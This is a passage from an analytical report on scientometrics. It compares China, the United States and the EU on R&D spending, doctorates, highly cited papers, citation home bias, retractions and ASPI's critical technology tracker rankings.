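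The EU ranks third in R&D spending at either rate. China spends 1.7 times as much as the EU at PPP, but only a little more at market rates. Between 2014 and 2024, EU spending fell as a share of the American total, from 70% to 60% at PPP and from 57% to 43% at market rates. In 2024, R&D spending after inflation grew by 3.4% in the United States and by 0.4% in the EU, and fell by 0.4% in Germany.

At market exchange rates, China's research spending also rose, from 8% of American spending in 2004 to 44% in 2014 and 50% in 2024. Without adjusting for inflation, spending grew by 6% in the United States in 2024 and by 8.2% in China in 2025. If those growth rates continued and the exchange rate did not change, China would catch up in the late 2050s. This is an illustration, not a forecast. At PPP, China has already caught up, so the comparison depends heavily on how the currencies are converted.

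### Intensity and basic research

R&D intensity, which is R&D spending as a share of GDP, needs no currency conversion because both amounts are in the same currency. The United States leads the three powers at 3.4%. China spent 2.8% of its GDP on R&D in 2025, which ranked it 12th in the world, according to Xinhua. The EU average has been 2.1% since 2020, but members differ widely. Germany's 3.1% is closer to the American figure than to the EU average.

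Countries also differ in the types of research they do. Basic research seeks new knowledge with no particular use in view, applied research has a practical aim, and experimental development turns existing knowledge into new products and processes. The National Science Board estimates that basic research made up 14.6% of American R&D in 2024. In China it made up about 7.2% in 2025, while experimental development made up more than 80%, compared with 67% in the United States.

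China spent about 250 billion yuan on basic research in 2024, calculated from Xinhua's growth rates. The United States spent $145 billion, about twice as much as China at PPP ($71 billion) and four times as much at market rates ($35 billion). This lead is much more secure than China's lead in total spending, though the organisations that report the spending decide for themselves what counts as basic rather than applied research, which is partly a matter of judgement. China is also catching up, and its spending on basic research grew by 13.3% in 2025.

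American basic research depends heavily on public money. The federal government paid for 40% of it in 2024, down from 58% in 2000, while business's share rose from 19% to 34%. The OECD reports that the US government's R&D budget fell by 7.9% after inflation in 2025. If basic research is cut proportionally, the part of the American research system that is furthest ahead of China's will shrink.

Chinese researchers nevertheless publish more than twice as many papers as Americans do. This is probably partly because engineering, much of which is applied research, is China's largest field, with 27% of its papers. Spending on basic research is therefore a weak guide to how much a country publishes.

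### Researchers, and where they train

China has the most researchers of any country, followed by the United States, according to NISTEP's *我が国の研究活動の国際化の状況* (2025). Such totals count all researchers equally, whatever their experience or achievements, so many analysts look at doctorates instead. China passed the United States in science and engineering doctorates in 2019. In the latest comparable figures, China awarded about 53,000 (2022), the United States 45,000 (2023) and India 23,000 (2021). The National Science Board's ranking lists countries individually, so it has no entry for the EU as a whole.

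China's lead comes entirely from engineering and computer science, in which it awarded 30,000 doctorates and the United States awarded 15,000. In all other sciences combined, American universities awarded about 30,000 and Chinese universities 23,000. The United States has about a quarter of China's population, so it trains more than three times as many doctoral scientists and engineers per head.

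These figures are based on where people studied, regardless of where they came from. Students on temporary visas earned 38% of American science and engineering doctorates in 2024, with higher shares in computer and information sciences (61%) and engineering (54%). At the overall rate, about 28,000 of the 45,000 doctorates went to citizens and permanent residents, just over half the Chinese total.

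Whether doctorates earned by foreign students in the United States should count as American depends on whether the graduates stay, and most do. The National Science Board found that 73% of foreign students who received their doctorates between 2017 and 2019 were still in the country in 2023, as were 68% of those who graduated between 2012 and 2014. The figure for Chinese graduates was about 84% in both groups. For Indian graduates it was 86% in the later group and 75% in the earlier one. People born abroad made up 46% of the scientists and engineers with doctorates working in the United States in 2023.

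All these graduates had chosen the United States before the recent fall in foreign enrolment. In autumn 2025 about 463,000 foreign students were enrolled in American science and engineering degrees, 9% fewer than a year earlier. Nearly all of the fall was at master's level, where enrolment dropped by 24%. The number of master's students from India fell by 39% and from China by 8%, while the number from all other countries rose by 9%. Doctoral enrolment hardly changed, so the supply of future researchers had held up so far, although some master's students go on to doctorates and many others take technical jobs.

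Competition for foreign students had been growing. The United States still had the most in 2023, with 957,000 across all subjects, but that was 3% fewer than in 2017. Over the same period, the number of foreign students rose by 85% in Canada, 72% in the United Kingdom and 63% in Germany, which had 423,000 in 2023. Some of Europe's gain may be temporary, but Germany at least has become a serious alternative to the United States.

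### Dividing a paper between countries

Papers are harder to assign to countries than money, because so many have authors in several. Imagine a paper with six authors. Three work at one university in Wuhan, two at separate laboratories in Boston and Chicago, and one at an institute in Munich. Under whole counting, each country gets full credit for the paper. Under fractional counting, the countries share one credit, but statisticians divide it in different ways:

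| Counting rule | China | United States | Germany | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Fractional, by author | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 1 |
| Fractional, by address | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Fractional, by country | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |

China contributed the most when counting by author, and the United States did when counting by address. The National Science Board divides credit for each paper among its authors when it measures volume. *The European Union, China, and the United States in the Top-1%* (Leydesdorff, Wagner and Bornmann, 2014) describes dividing it among addresses.

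Whole counting measures how many papers a country took part in, and fractional counting measures roughly how much of the work it did. Countries' shares also add up to 100% under fractional counting, but not under whole counting. But fractional counting penalises a country for working with foreigners, since every foreign co-author takes away some of the credit.

The choice between whole and fractional counting matters more for the United States than for China. American researchers had foreign co-authors on 41% of their papers in 2024, or nearly 240,000. That implies a total of about 585,000 papers under whole counting, compared with 440,000 under fractional counting. Chinese researchers had foreign co-authors on 16% of their papers, down from a peak of 22% in 2018, so whole counting would raise their total much less, from 1.08 million to perhaps 1.2 million. China therefore publishes about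 twice as many papers as the United States under whole counting, and about two and a half times as many under fractional counting.

Japan's number of highly cited papers kept rising under whole counting but fell for years under fractional counting, as NISTEP's *「科学研究のベンチマーキング 2023」を公表します* (2023) describes. Japanese scientists were taking part in more of the world's highly cited research while contributing a smaller share of it. China ranked first in total papers and in highly cited papers under both counting methods.

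### Finding the most cited papers

A paper's citations are the later papers that refer to it. Raw citation counts are misleading because habits differ between fields. Cell biologists write many papers with long lists of references, and mathematicians write fewer papers with shorter lists, so a good paper in mathematics may have fewer citations than an ordinary one in biology. Field normalisation corrects for this by comparing each paper only with others of its kind. A simple version works as follows:

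1. Sort all the world's papers into groups by field and year of publication.
2. Rank the papers in each group by number of citations.
3. Draw a line under the top 1% or the top 10% of each group.
4. Count each country's papers above the lines, using whole or fractional counting. This gives the country's total.
5. Divide that total by the number of papers the country published. This gives its rate.

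If a paper needed 90 citations to be in the top 1% in cell biology and 25 in mathematics, a paper with 40 citations would count as highly cited only in mathematics. A country whose papers are exactly average has 1% of them in the top 1% and 10% in the top 10%.

Wagner, Zhang and Leydesdorff (2022), in *A discussion of measuring the top-1% most-highly cited publications*, left out the first step. They took all 2,041,287 papers from 2019 in the Web of Science, a large database of journals, and ranked them in a single list. One per cent of that number is 20,413, and the paper in that position had 38 citations in March 2021, so every paper with at least 38 belonged to the top 1%. They then counted each country's papers above the line, using whole counting:

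| | All papers, 2019 | Papers in top 1% | Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU (27 members) | 536,932 | 6,074 | 1.13 |
| China | 504,695 | 8,422 | 1.67 |
| United States | 492,448 | 7,959 | 1.62 |

In a single search of one database, the EU had the most papers and China had the most highly cited papers. China also had the highest rate of highly cited papers, but its lead over the United States was not statistically significant.

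Wagner and colleagues had two objections to field normalisation. The first was that most databases assign a paper to a field according to its journal, using categories that go back to the 1960s. Journals often publish work from several fields, and general ones such as *Nature* publish work from nearly all of them. Companies and institutes also use different lists of anywhere from a few dozen to more than 4,000 categories, so a country's score depends partly on which list the analyst chose.

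The second objection is to a common form of normalisation, dividing a paper's citations by the average for its field. A few highly cited papers can distort that average badly. If ten papers have 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 80 citations, the average is 10, and nine of them are below it.

David Campbell is the chief scientist of Science-Metrix, which analyses publications for the National Science Board. He replied that without normalisation, the fields where papers cite the most other work will always do best. This seems arithmetically right to me, and it is a serious problem for comparisons between countries, because countries specialise in different fields.

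China is strong in materials science and chemistry, whose papers tend to collect citations quickly, so a single worldwide list probably overstates its standing. The objection to averages is sound, but one can compare papers within fields without using averages. Leydesdorff and colleagues did this in 2014 by ranking papers within each of 226 fields.

Older papers have had more time to collect citations. In March 2021, a paper from 2019 needed 38 citations to be in the top 1% for its year, while one from 2015 needed 140. Analysts therefore compare papers only with others from the same year, and many wait a few years before judging them. Rankings based on recent papers are more current, but they are more likely to change as citations accumulate.

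### The results published in 2026

Three widely quoted rankings appeared in 2026, and they measure different things using similar data. NISTEP counts how many of the world's 10% most-cited papers each country produces. The National Science Board's main measure of quality is the share of each country's own papers that are among the 1% most cited. The Nature Index (2026), from the publisher Springer Nature, counts papers in selected journals, regardless of citations.

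| | NISTEP | National Science Board | Nature Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Number of top-10% papers a year | Share of own papers in top 1% | Papers in selected outlets |
| Years of publication | 2022–2024 | 2022 | 2025 |
| Counting | Fractional | Whole | Fractional |
| China | 84,392 (1st) | 1.3% | 1st |
| United States | 29,911 (2nd) | 1.7% | 2nd |
| European Union | Members ranked separately | 1.3% | Members ranked separately |

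NISTEP's figures, which cover the natural sciences including medicine, give China 2.8 times as many papers in the top 10% by citations as the United States. Britain is a distant third with 7,696, according to *Despite High Spending, Japan Trails Global Leaders in Top-Cited Science Papers*. Japan published 66,214 papers a year, the fifth most in the world, but it ranks 13th for highly cited papers. Only 3,163 of its papers, or 4.8%, were in the top 10%, which is less than half the world average rate.

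This ranking treats the EU's 27 countries separately. In NISTEP's 2024 edition, Germany was fifth, Italy sixth, France tenth and Spain eleventh. Fractional counts can be added without counting any paper twice, so the EU's members could be combined into a single entry, which would rank far higher, probably close to the United States.

China's lead is much larger in the NISTEP figures than in the National Science Board's data, which suggest that China produced about one and a half times as many top-1% papers as the United States in 2022. Several differences in method help explain the gap. NISTEP uses later years, in which China had grown further, and leaves out the social sciences. It also sets a lower threshold for top papers and uses fractional counting, which reduces American researchers' credit more than Chinese researchers'. JST's *Research paper status of major countries* (2025) notes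 that Chinese researchers also supply an unusually large share of the citations to their country's top papers, 67% compared with 23% for American researchers.

The National Science Board also puts China far ahead in volume, with 31% of the world's papers in 2024. The American lead in the rate of highly cited papers would probably be smaller under fractional counting, because whole counting gives each partner full credit for a highly cited joint paper, and Americans have more foreign partners. Wagner and colleagues found that papers with authors from two of the three powers were almost twice as likely to reach the top 1%, and that papers with authors from all three were about twice as likely as those with authors from two.

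The rates also vary by field. In materials science, 2.1% of American papers were in the top 1%, a higher share than for China or the EU, although China publishes a lot of research in that field. In engineering and chemistry, the American and Chinese rates were similar. In the social sciences, China's rate was 3.3%, far higher than any other large producer's.

In the Nature Index, by contrast, the United States leads in the social sciences. Both results can be true because a country can publish relatively few papers in a field and still have a large share of them widely cited. The United States also leads the index in health sciences, and China leads in the other five subject areas. China's lead is largest in chemistry, where it had 53% of the total in 2025 and the United States had 15%, according to *China leads latest Nature Index rankings, highlighting growing scientific strength* (Yue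 and Guo, 2026). China's overall score rose by 22.4% in a year and the American score by 4.2%.

Germany came third overall, with growth of 2.7%, and France and Italy were also in the top ten. The Nature Index has no entry for the EU as a whole.

The choice of journals largely determines what the index measures. It counts every paper in a listed journal, whether or not anyone cites it, and leaves out papers published elsewhere, however good they are. In 2026 the publisher added 17 journals and a conference in applied science, where Chinese institutions hold the top 31 places, and 15 journals in social science, where nine of the top ten institutions are American. It recalculated the 2024 scores using the expanded list, so the growth rates are sound, but the new scores are not comparable with those in older editions.

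### When China moved ahead

The same choices affect when China is found to have overtaken its rivals. Leydesdorff and colleagues studied highly cited papers from 2000 to 2010, using field normalisation and whole counting. The United States was far above the world average, especially in the top 1%, while the EU was close to the average and China was below it. They expected the EU to overtake the United States soon in its share of top-10% papers, and wrote that competition from China at this level was "not an issue". But China's share of the top 1% was already growing by 0.85 percentage points a year, and this judgement was out of date within a decade.

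Later studies disagree about when China passed the other two:

| Measure | Source | Passed the EU | Passed the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total papers | National Science Board | No EU date | 2017 |
| Number of top-10% papers | FACTA, citing NISTEP | No EU date | 2019 |
| Rate in top 1%, without field normalisation | Wagner and colleagues | 2015 | 2019 |
| Rate in top 1%, with field normalisation | European Commission researchers, 2021 | 2016 | Not yet |
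| Rate in top 1%, with field normalisation | National Science Board | About level in 2022 | Not by 2022 |

Field normalisation moved the date at which China passed the EU by only a year in the Commission's study, but by at least seven years in the National Science Board's. It also turned a narrow Chinese lead over the United States in 2019 into an American lead that still existed in 2022. Normalisation cannot be the only cause of these differences, because the studies also used different databases and sets of fields.

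Down To Earth's *China surpasses US in research spending* gives the latest date, 2024, for China overtaking the United States in total papers. But Wagner and colleagues found more papers with a Chinese address than with an American one for 2019, so the 2024 date must rest on a different database or a narrower definition of a paper.

The evidence best supports about 2019 as the year China took the lead in the number of highly cited papers. There is no agreed date for a lead in the share of a country's papers that are highly cited, and China had not yet passed the United States on this measure in field-normalised figures up to 2022.

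## Whether citations overstate China's lead

China leads in highly cited papers, but 67% of the citations to its top papers come from China itself, while only 23% of the citations to top American papers come from Americans. Sceptics infer that China ranks so high because its scientists cite one another, and that scientists elsewhere think less of their work than the rankings suggest.

The home share alone cannot settle this, because a large country would have a high one even if nobody favoured compatriots. If researchers chose their references without regard to nationality, a country that wrote 30% of the world's papers would also write about 30% of the world's reference lists, so about 30% of the citations to its papers would come from home. For a country that wrote 1% of the papers, the figure would be about 1%. China's output has grown so fast that its home share would have risen in any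 case. Home bias is the part of the home share that size does not explain, and two recent studies of it reached nearly opposite conclusions about China.

### Subtracting what size explains

*Paper tiger?* (Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay, 2025) provides the sceptics' best evidence. It analyses 3.75 million articles published from 2000 to 2021 in 461 leading English-language journals across 20 fields, and 202 million citations to them from the whole Web of Science, including papers in lesser journals. It counts both citing and cited papers fractionally by address.

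A country's home bias can be measured as the share of citations to its papers that come from its own researchers, minus its share of the world's papers. Researchers in China supplied 57.2% of the citations to Chinese articles and wrote 14.9% of the world's papers, so China's home bias is 42.3 percentage points. The United States has a home bias of 15.9 points (37.1% minus 21.2%). Iran and India are tied for second at 23.2 points, and all of the 20 largest producers have some home bias.

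Qiu and colleagues tested several innocent explanations for China's home bias. China had the largest bias in 18 of the 20 fields, so specialising in fields where everyone cites compatriots does not explain it. Allowing for distance and language made little difference. China's home bias in exports, measured with a similar formula, was among the lowest, so the cause probably lies in Chinese research and not in a general habit of dealing with compatriots. They suggest that scientists may cite senior colleagues who will judge their grants and promotions. They did not test this, but it fits their finding that in countries with a strong home bias, citations from home are less likely than foreign ones to come from papers on a related topic.

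To correct the rankings, they kept all foreign citations and cut home citations to the level that size would predict. If *h* is a country's home share and *p* is its share of the world's papers, foreign citations make up 1 − *h* of the total, and size alone would add *p* from home. The formula is therefore simple:

corrected citations = all citations × (1 − *h* + *p*) = all citations × (1 − home bias)

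The correction reduces China's citations from 16.9 million to about 9.8 million, and America's from 81 million to about 68 million. Britain and Germany, which have 13.8 million and 12.2 million before the correction, lose fewer, so China drops from second place to fourth. In citations per article, China falls from 14th (39.7) to 20th (23.0). The United States ranks first on that measure before the correction, with 71.4.

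China's fourth place in this ranking is a poor guide to its standing in 2026, because the ranking combines articles from 22 years and so reflects China's average standing over the first two decades of the century. China wrote 1.1% of the articles in these journals in 2000 and 25.8% in 2021, and older articles have had longer to collect citations. Even before the correction, the United States had nearly five times as many citations as China, a gap unlike any in current rankings.

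### Reshuffling the citations

In *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact*, Deng, Ma and Liu (2026) used a much larger sample of over 44 million papers from 1980 to 2025, with 1.8 billion citation links between them. To estimate the home share expected without national preferences, they swapped the links at random while keeping the years fixed. For example, if a 2018 paper from Wuhan cites a Chinese article from 2010 and a 2018 paper from Leeds cites a British article from 2010, a swap might have the Wuhan paper cite the British article and the Leeds paper cite the Chinese one. Each paper still makes and receives the same number of citations.

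They reshuffled the network ten times and divided each country's actual home share by its share in the reshuffled versions. A ratio of 1 means no bias, and a ratio of 2 means twice as many home citations as chance would produce.

China's actual home share was the highest of the five countries compared, at over 50% and still rising. But its expected share was also among the highest, and had grown with its output. China's ratio of actual to expected share was therefore low compared with those of the United States, Britain, Germany and India, and it was falling.

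Deng and colleagues also examined what share of the references in Chinese papers goes to Chinese work. That ratio has also declined for about fifteen years, though it remains above 1. They conclude that much of China's apparent home bias is an effect of scale.

### Why the two studies disagree

The first reason is that Qiu and colleagues subtract the expected share from the actual share, while Deng and colleagues divide the actual share by the expected one. Neither team compares the two methods, but the figures in *Paper tiger?* are enough to do so. The last two columns of the table below are new calculations from those figures. The results for India and Iran are approximate because their shares of world papers are so small.

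| | Home share of citations (%) | Share of world papers (%) | Difference (points) | Ratio | Home papers' likelihood of citing, relative to foreign papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 57.2 | 14.9 | 42.3 | 3.8 | 7.6 |
| United States | 37.1 | 21.2 | 15.9 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| India | 26.8 | 3.6 | 23.2 | 7 | 10 |
| Iran | 24.8 | 1.6 | 23.2 | 15 | 20 |

By subtraction, China is the most biased of the four by a wide margin. By division, Iran and India are far ahead of it.

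Dividing a country's home share by its share of world papers makes large countries look less biased, because a home share cannot exceed 100%. A country with a quarter of the world's papers cannot have a ratio above 4, while Iran's could in principle pass 60. This also helps explain why one team finds that China's bias is growing and the other finds that it is shrinking. Suppose a country's share of world papers rises from 5% to 25%, while its home share rises from 30% to 55%. Its bias grows from 25 points to 30 if the shares are subtracted, but falls from 6 to 2.2 if they are divided.

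The last column avoids the ceiling by comparing how likely papers from inside and outside a country are to cite one of that country's articles. A Chinese paper was 7.6 times as likely as a foreign one to cite a given Chinese article. In the invented example, this measure falls from about 8 to under 4, so the decline that Deng and colleagues found is probably not just an artifact of the division.

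The choice of arithmetic does not explain the whole gap, because China's ratio in the table is still twice the American one. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from timing. Qiu and colleagues compare China's home share with its average share of papers over the whole period, but an article from 2018 can only receive citations from 2018 onwards. By then China was writing about 26% of the world's papers, according to the team's companion study, *Who stands on the shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?* (2025). If 26% is the right comparison, China's ratio drops from 3.8 to 2.2. America's share of papers was shrinking, so the same adjustment would raise its ratio. Reshuffling avoids this problem because it keeps the years fixed.

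When Qiu and colleagues used separate benchmarks for each field and for four periods, China's bias came to about 30 points, down from 42 but still large. The average country's bias was 3 points, although that average covers nearly 190 countries, most of which publish very little.

The samples also differ. Qiu and colleagues count citations only to articles in leading journals, while Deng and colleagues include ordinary journals, where papers in many countries deal with local matters and attract local readers. Including these journals could make China look less unusual. Rankings of science powers are mostly about top papers, so the narrower sample is closer to what they measure.

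The teams also assign papers to countries differently, which again affects China least. Deng and colleagues assign each paper to the country of its first author. If a German and a French laboratory jointly write a paper that cites an earlier joint paper of theirs, and a German is first author of both, this rule counts the citation as wholly German and domestic. If both papers are instead split by address, only half of the German share of that citation comes from Germany. Splitting therefore lowers the home share of countries that collaborate a lot, such as Germany, more than it lowers China's.

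The reshuffling makes China look more biased than it is because it ignores fields. A materials scientist's references may end up in a paper on heart disease. Researchers in China write close to half the articles in leading materials science journals, so materials scientists would cite a lot of Chinese work even if they ignored nationality. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that some of the bias they measure may reflect where the expertise is.

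The two studies suggest that Chinese researchers favour Chinese papers by more than China's size explains, and in leading journals probably by more than Americans favour American ones. But the 42-point figure overstates the difference, and China's preference for its own papers is not exceptional.

Home bias probably inflates China's lead in NISTEP's count of top-10% papers considerably, but a rough calculation suggests that China would still lead without it. In 2024 China wrote 31% of the world's papers and the United States about 12%. Chinese top papers get 67% of their citations from China, and American ones get 23% from the United States, which is 36 and 11 percentage points more than the countries' shares of papers predict. Without that excess, Chinese top papers would keep 64% of their citations and American ones 89%, so a Chinese paper would need about 1.4 times as many citations as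 an American one to reach the same corrected score. Many Chinese papers would drop out of the top 10%, but nearly two-thirds of those in NISTEP's count would have to do so before the United States drew level.

### Too few citations from abroad

A high home share can also mean that foreigners cite a country too little. Suppose a Chinese article receives 40 citations from China and 60 from abroad, a home share of 40%. If foreign researchers had overlooked it half the time, it would have 40 and 30, and the home share would be 57%, even though Chinese researchers cited it no more often. The correction in *Paper tiger?* would then remove some of the Chinese citations, so foreign neglect would lower the article's citation count twice.

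There is good evidence of such neglect in chemistry, one of China's strongest subjects. In their companion study, Qiu and colleagues measured how often American researchers cited 751 of the most productive chemists outside the United States, 156 of whom worked in China. Across chemistry, Chinese articles received 48% fewer American citations than articles from other foreign countries. Much of that gap had causes other than neglect, since it shrank to 24% among articles from the same year and journal.

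The team then matched articles much more closely, pairing each Chinese article with at least one from another country that appeared in the same journal and year. Paired articles also had similar numbers of authors and, after a correction for home bias, similar numbers of citations from outside the United States. For each article, the team listed later American papers on closely related topics that could reasonably have cited it. On average, 3.2% of these papers cited it. They were about 0.9 percentage points less likely to cite a Chinese article, a discount of 28%. Articles from the other leading chemistry nations had no such discount.

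Qiu and colleagues think the most likely explanation for the discount is that Chinese chemists have weaker networks in America, so Americans hear less about their work. Prejudice against Chinese people does not seem to be the cause. Forty chemists with Chinese names who worked outside mainland China faced no discount, and neither did Chinese articles when the American paper had an author with a Chinese name. The discount was less than half as large for chemists in China who had trained in the United States. Fear of fraud also explains little, because Chinese articles did not fare significantly worse in subfields with retractions.

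American patents also cited Chinese articles 30% to 42% less often than closely matched articles from elsewhere, depending on the matching. This is a useful check because inventors have less reason than academics to cite work to please its author. But 87% of the articles had no citations from American patents, so these estimates depend on the other 13%. The study also covers only elite scientists in one subject, and matching cannot guarantee that two articles are equally good.

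For science in general, *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 39 million publications from 95 countries between 2000 and 2022. It estimated each country's preference for citing another by modelling citations between cities and allowing for each city's output, the distance between cities, the age of the cited work and how much citation each city tends to attract. Other countries' preference for Chinese work rose over the period but stayed negative, while their preference for American work was strongly positive. Chinese researchers readily cited American papers, but American researchers showed almost no preference for citing Chinese ones.

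This is weaker evidence of unfairness than the chemistry study. If researchers everywhere outside China cite papers from Chinese cities less than expected, the papers may be less useful or foreigners may be neglecting them, and citations alone cannot show which. The model's answer depends partly on assumptions that Wu, Huang and colleagues chose in advance. They concede that more complicated mechanisms may explain the preferences they found.

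Weak contact with foreign researchers could become a bigger problem for China as its research becomes more domestic. According to *The Securitization of Science* (2026), 82% of Chinese papers in 2025 had no foreign co-author, up from 77% in 2018. In 2018, these purely domestic papers received 15% fewer citations than the world average for their field and year, and they reached that average only around 2024 or 2025. Home bias has probably helped them reach it, since the count includes citations from China.

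### Retractions and paper mills

Journals retract articles when errors or misconduct make them unreliable, and China has a serious problem with retractions. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) analysed 46,087 retractions since 1997 and found that China had the largest share at all ten publishers. Chinese institutions accounted for more than half of the national affiliations on the retracted papers but only 16.5% of all research output over the period, according to Chemistry World's *More than half of all retracted papers are from China, analysis finds*. More than 91% of the Chinese affiliations were on papers with no foreign partner, so the problem is mostly domestic.

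Many of these papers came from paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated research. Hospital doctors are frequent customers, since they are under pressure to publish but may have little time for research. In July 2026 China's National Health Commission published its fifth batch of penalties for dealing with paper mills. In one case, two doctors had bought experimental data for an article about enlarged prostates. Both lost access to state research funding for ten years. The first author also had to return the reward for the paper and could not take graduate students for three years.

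That article dated from January 2020, so the punishment came more than six years later. Because of delays like this, retraction figures for recent papers are too low. Conversely, a country or publisher that investigates more will also retract more. Oppenlaender found that Elsevier had retracted about 4 of every 10,000 papers and Hindawi 320, a difference that reflects when and how publishers act as much as the honesty of their authors. According to the American Institute of Physics, Kate Travis of Retraction Watch, a blog that tracks retractions, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that the rise in retractions was not necessarily bad, because it meant that the literature was being cleaned up.

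How much false papers inflate a country's ranking depends on their share of its output. The Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP, using data that *Nature* compiled, reports that journals had retracted 0.3% of China's papers from 2014 to 2024, three times the world average. At that rate, China would lose about 3,200 of its 1.08 million papers from 2024. Even if ten times that many were bad, removing them would still leave China with more than twice as many papers as the United States.

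The financial estimate in Times Higher Education's *China ‘spends $7 million’ on research for retracted papers* (2026) is also small, a tiny fraction of a national research budget of hundreds of billions.

Fraud can still do damage that these totals miss. A fabricated paper's reference list may add citations to other Chinese papers, and honest researchers may waste time trying to build on the paper. The damage is also concentrated in certain institutions. Jilin University has 789 entries in the database behind RetractBASE's *2025 Annual report*, more than any other institution worldwide. Retractions are a good reason to distrust raw output from certain hospitals and universities, but they don't explain China's overall lead well.

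### Originality and leadership

Citations show that other researchers used a paper, but not whether it changed their field. Measures of disruption try to capture this by asking whether later researchers cite a paper instead of the work it was based on. Deng and colleagues calculate it for each reference in a paper:

disruption = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*)

Here *a* is the number of later papers that cite the new paper but not the older one, *b* is the number that cite both, and *c* is the number that cite only the older one. If these are 60, 20 and 20, the score is 0.4. If they are 10, 70 and 20, the score is −0.6, which suggests that the new paper extended the older one without replacing it. A paper's average score over all its references shows how far it broke with earlier work. The same calculation on the papers that cite it shows whether they displaced it. The most original papers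 should displace earlier work and not be displaced by the papers that cite them.

Chinese papers have been catching up with Western ones since 2000 on the first test. They still lag on the second, though the gap is narrowing. This fits the finding by Lockhart and colleagues that China leads in papers that follow up new areas, while the United States and Europe lead in papers that start them.

But disruption scores also depend on citations, so home bias affects them too. When a Chinese researcher cites a Chinese paper but not the foreign work it builds on, the Chinese paper looks more disruptive, whatever its merits. Part of the progress that Deng and colleagues report may therefore come from the home bias they set out to rule out.

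Leadership of international teams is a better check on home bias, because it does not depend on who cites whom. In the study that projected parity between American and Chinese team leaders in 2027 or 2028, Wu, Esposito and Evans inferred who led each paper, since most journals do not report this. They trained a model on about 80,000 papers in high-profile journals that describe what each author did, according to Physics World's *Scientific collaborations increasingly more likely to be led by Chinese scientists*. They counted a scientist as a leader if the model's estimated probability of leadership was above 65%. By this count, the number of scientists in China leading joint work with Americans rose from 4,429 in 2010–2012 to 12,714 by 2023.

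China has advanced further with European partners. It reached parity with Britain in 2019. The model projected that it would reach parity with the EU between 2025 and 2027, and with the United States before 2030 in eight of 11 technologies that the American government considers critical, including AI and semiconductors.

China's progress extends to the most prestigious journals, where foreign competition is strongest. Wu, Esposito and Evans repeated the analysis for journals of different standing, and projected parity in the number of leaders by 2034 at the latest, even in the most prestigious group. China does much less well per scientist, and they projected no parity on that measure in the most prestigious journals, although a country can lower its own score by sending more students to join foreign projects. Still, citations from home cannot account for China's gain in leaders.

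## Technology trackers and composite indexes

Many governments want to know which country leads in a particular technology, such as batteries or quantum computing, and national totals of papers or spending cannot show this. A technology tracker compares countries one technology at a time, usually by counting papers. A composite index weights many indicators, such as investment, patents and rocket launches, and adds them into a single score. The most widely quoted tracker, from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), ranks China first in 69 of 74 technologies. Harvard University's composite index ranks the United States first in all five sectors it covers.

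### From a technology to a list of papers

ASPI, a think tank in Canberra, has to write a search for each technology because no database labels its papers "advanced robotics" or "electric batteries". *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (Gaida, Wong-Leung and colleagues, 2023) describes the searches for the first edition, which covered 44 technologies. The team combined search terms with operators such as AND and OR, and ran each query on the Web of Science. It is hard to find most of the relevant papers without collecting too many irrelevant ones. A search for "battery" alone would return psychology papers about a battery of tests, while a search for "lithium-ion battery" would miss research on sodium batteries.

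The queries found 2.2 million papers from 2018 to 2022, with 871 for the smallest technology and 526,738 for the largest. For each technology, the team kept the 10% most cited papers and divided the credit for each paper among its authors. If an author had several employers, the team split that author's share equally between them. The country with the largest share of the credit ranks first. Later editions repeat the count for a more recent five-year period.

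ASPI keeps its search terms secret so that nobody can manipulate future rankings, but this prevents outsiders from checking whether a query happens to favour one country's specialities. The rankings are also less reliable in small fields. The top tenth of 871 papers is only 87, so a single paper can change a country's share by more than one percentage point. As a check, Gaida and colleagues calculated each country's H-index, the largest number *h* for which it has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. If different countries lead on the two measures, they consider the technology too close to call.

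Gaida and colleagues chose highly cited papers because inventors draw on them. Patents cite 80% of the papers in the top 0.01% by citations, 60% of those in the top 0.1% and 40% of those in the top 1%, but almost none in the bottom half. This supports counting the most highly cited papers, but it supports ASPI's measure less strongly because ASPI counts the whole top 10%. Nine-tenths of those papers rank below the top 1%, and patents presumably cite well under 40% of that group.

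### When a lead becomes a "monopoly risk"

ASPI also rates the risk that one country will come to monopolise a technology. For a high rating, the leading country must have at least three times the output of its nearest rival and at least eight of the world's top ten institutions in the field. For a medium rating it needs twice the output and five of the institutions. A country that meets only one of the two conditions stays at the lower rating. The first edition included these results:

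| Technology, 2018–2022 | Leader | Output relative to second country | Institutions in top ten | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric batteries | China | 5.5 | 8 | High |
| Advanced aircraft engines | China | 4.15 | 7 | Medium |
| Drones and swarming robots | China | 3.5 | 5 | Medium |
| Autonomous systems | China | 1.25 | 3 | Low |
| Space launch systems | United States | 1.08 | 1 | Low |

One more Chinese institution in the top ten would have moved the rating for aircraft engines to high, so a rating can change even when the research has barely changed. Ratings also depend on what counts as one institution. The Chinese Academy of Sciences has 116 institutes but can fill only one of the ten places.

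ASPI measures China's lead against the next single country, usually the United States. If it treated the European Union as one competitor, China's lead would be smaller wherever the EU's members together publish more than that country. Home bias probably affects these ratings more than it affects who comes first, because cutting China's excess home citations could bring a threefold lead below the threshold and still leave China well ahead. Gaida and colleagues acknowledge this bias but do not correct for it.

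"Monopoly" is a strong word for a lead in published research, because a monopolist can refuse to sell, while anyone can read and use a published paper. A country can withhold its experts' unpublished know-how, however, and ASPI may have this in mind when it offers the rating as an early sign of future dominance.

### China's advance since 2003

The tracker began with 44 technologies in March 2023 and has since grown to 74, according to ASPI's *Our Reports*. In August 2024 ASPI extended the record back to 2003, which shows how completely the order has changed:

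| Years of publication | Technologies | China first | United States first | High monopoly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–2007 | 64 | 3 | 60 | not given |
| 2018–2022 | 44 | 37 | 7 | 8 |
| 2019–2023 | 64 | 57 | 7 | 24 |
| 2020–2024 | 74 | 66 | 8 | 33 |
| 2021–2025 | 74 | 69 | 5 | 41 |

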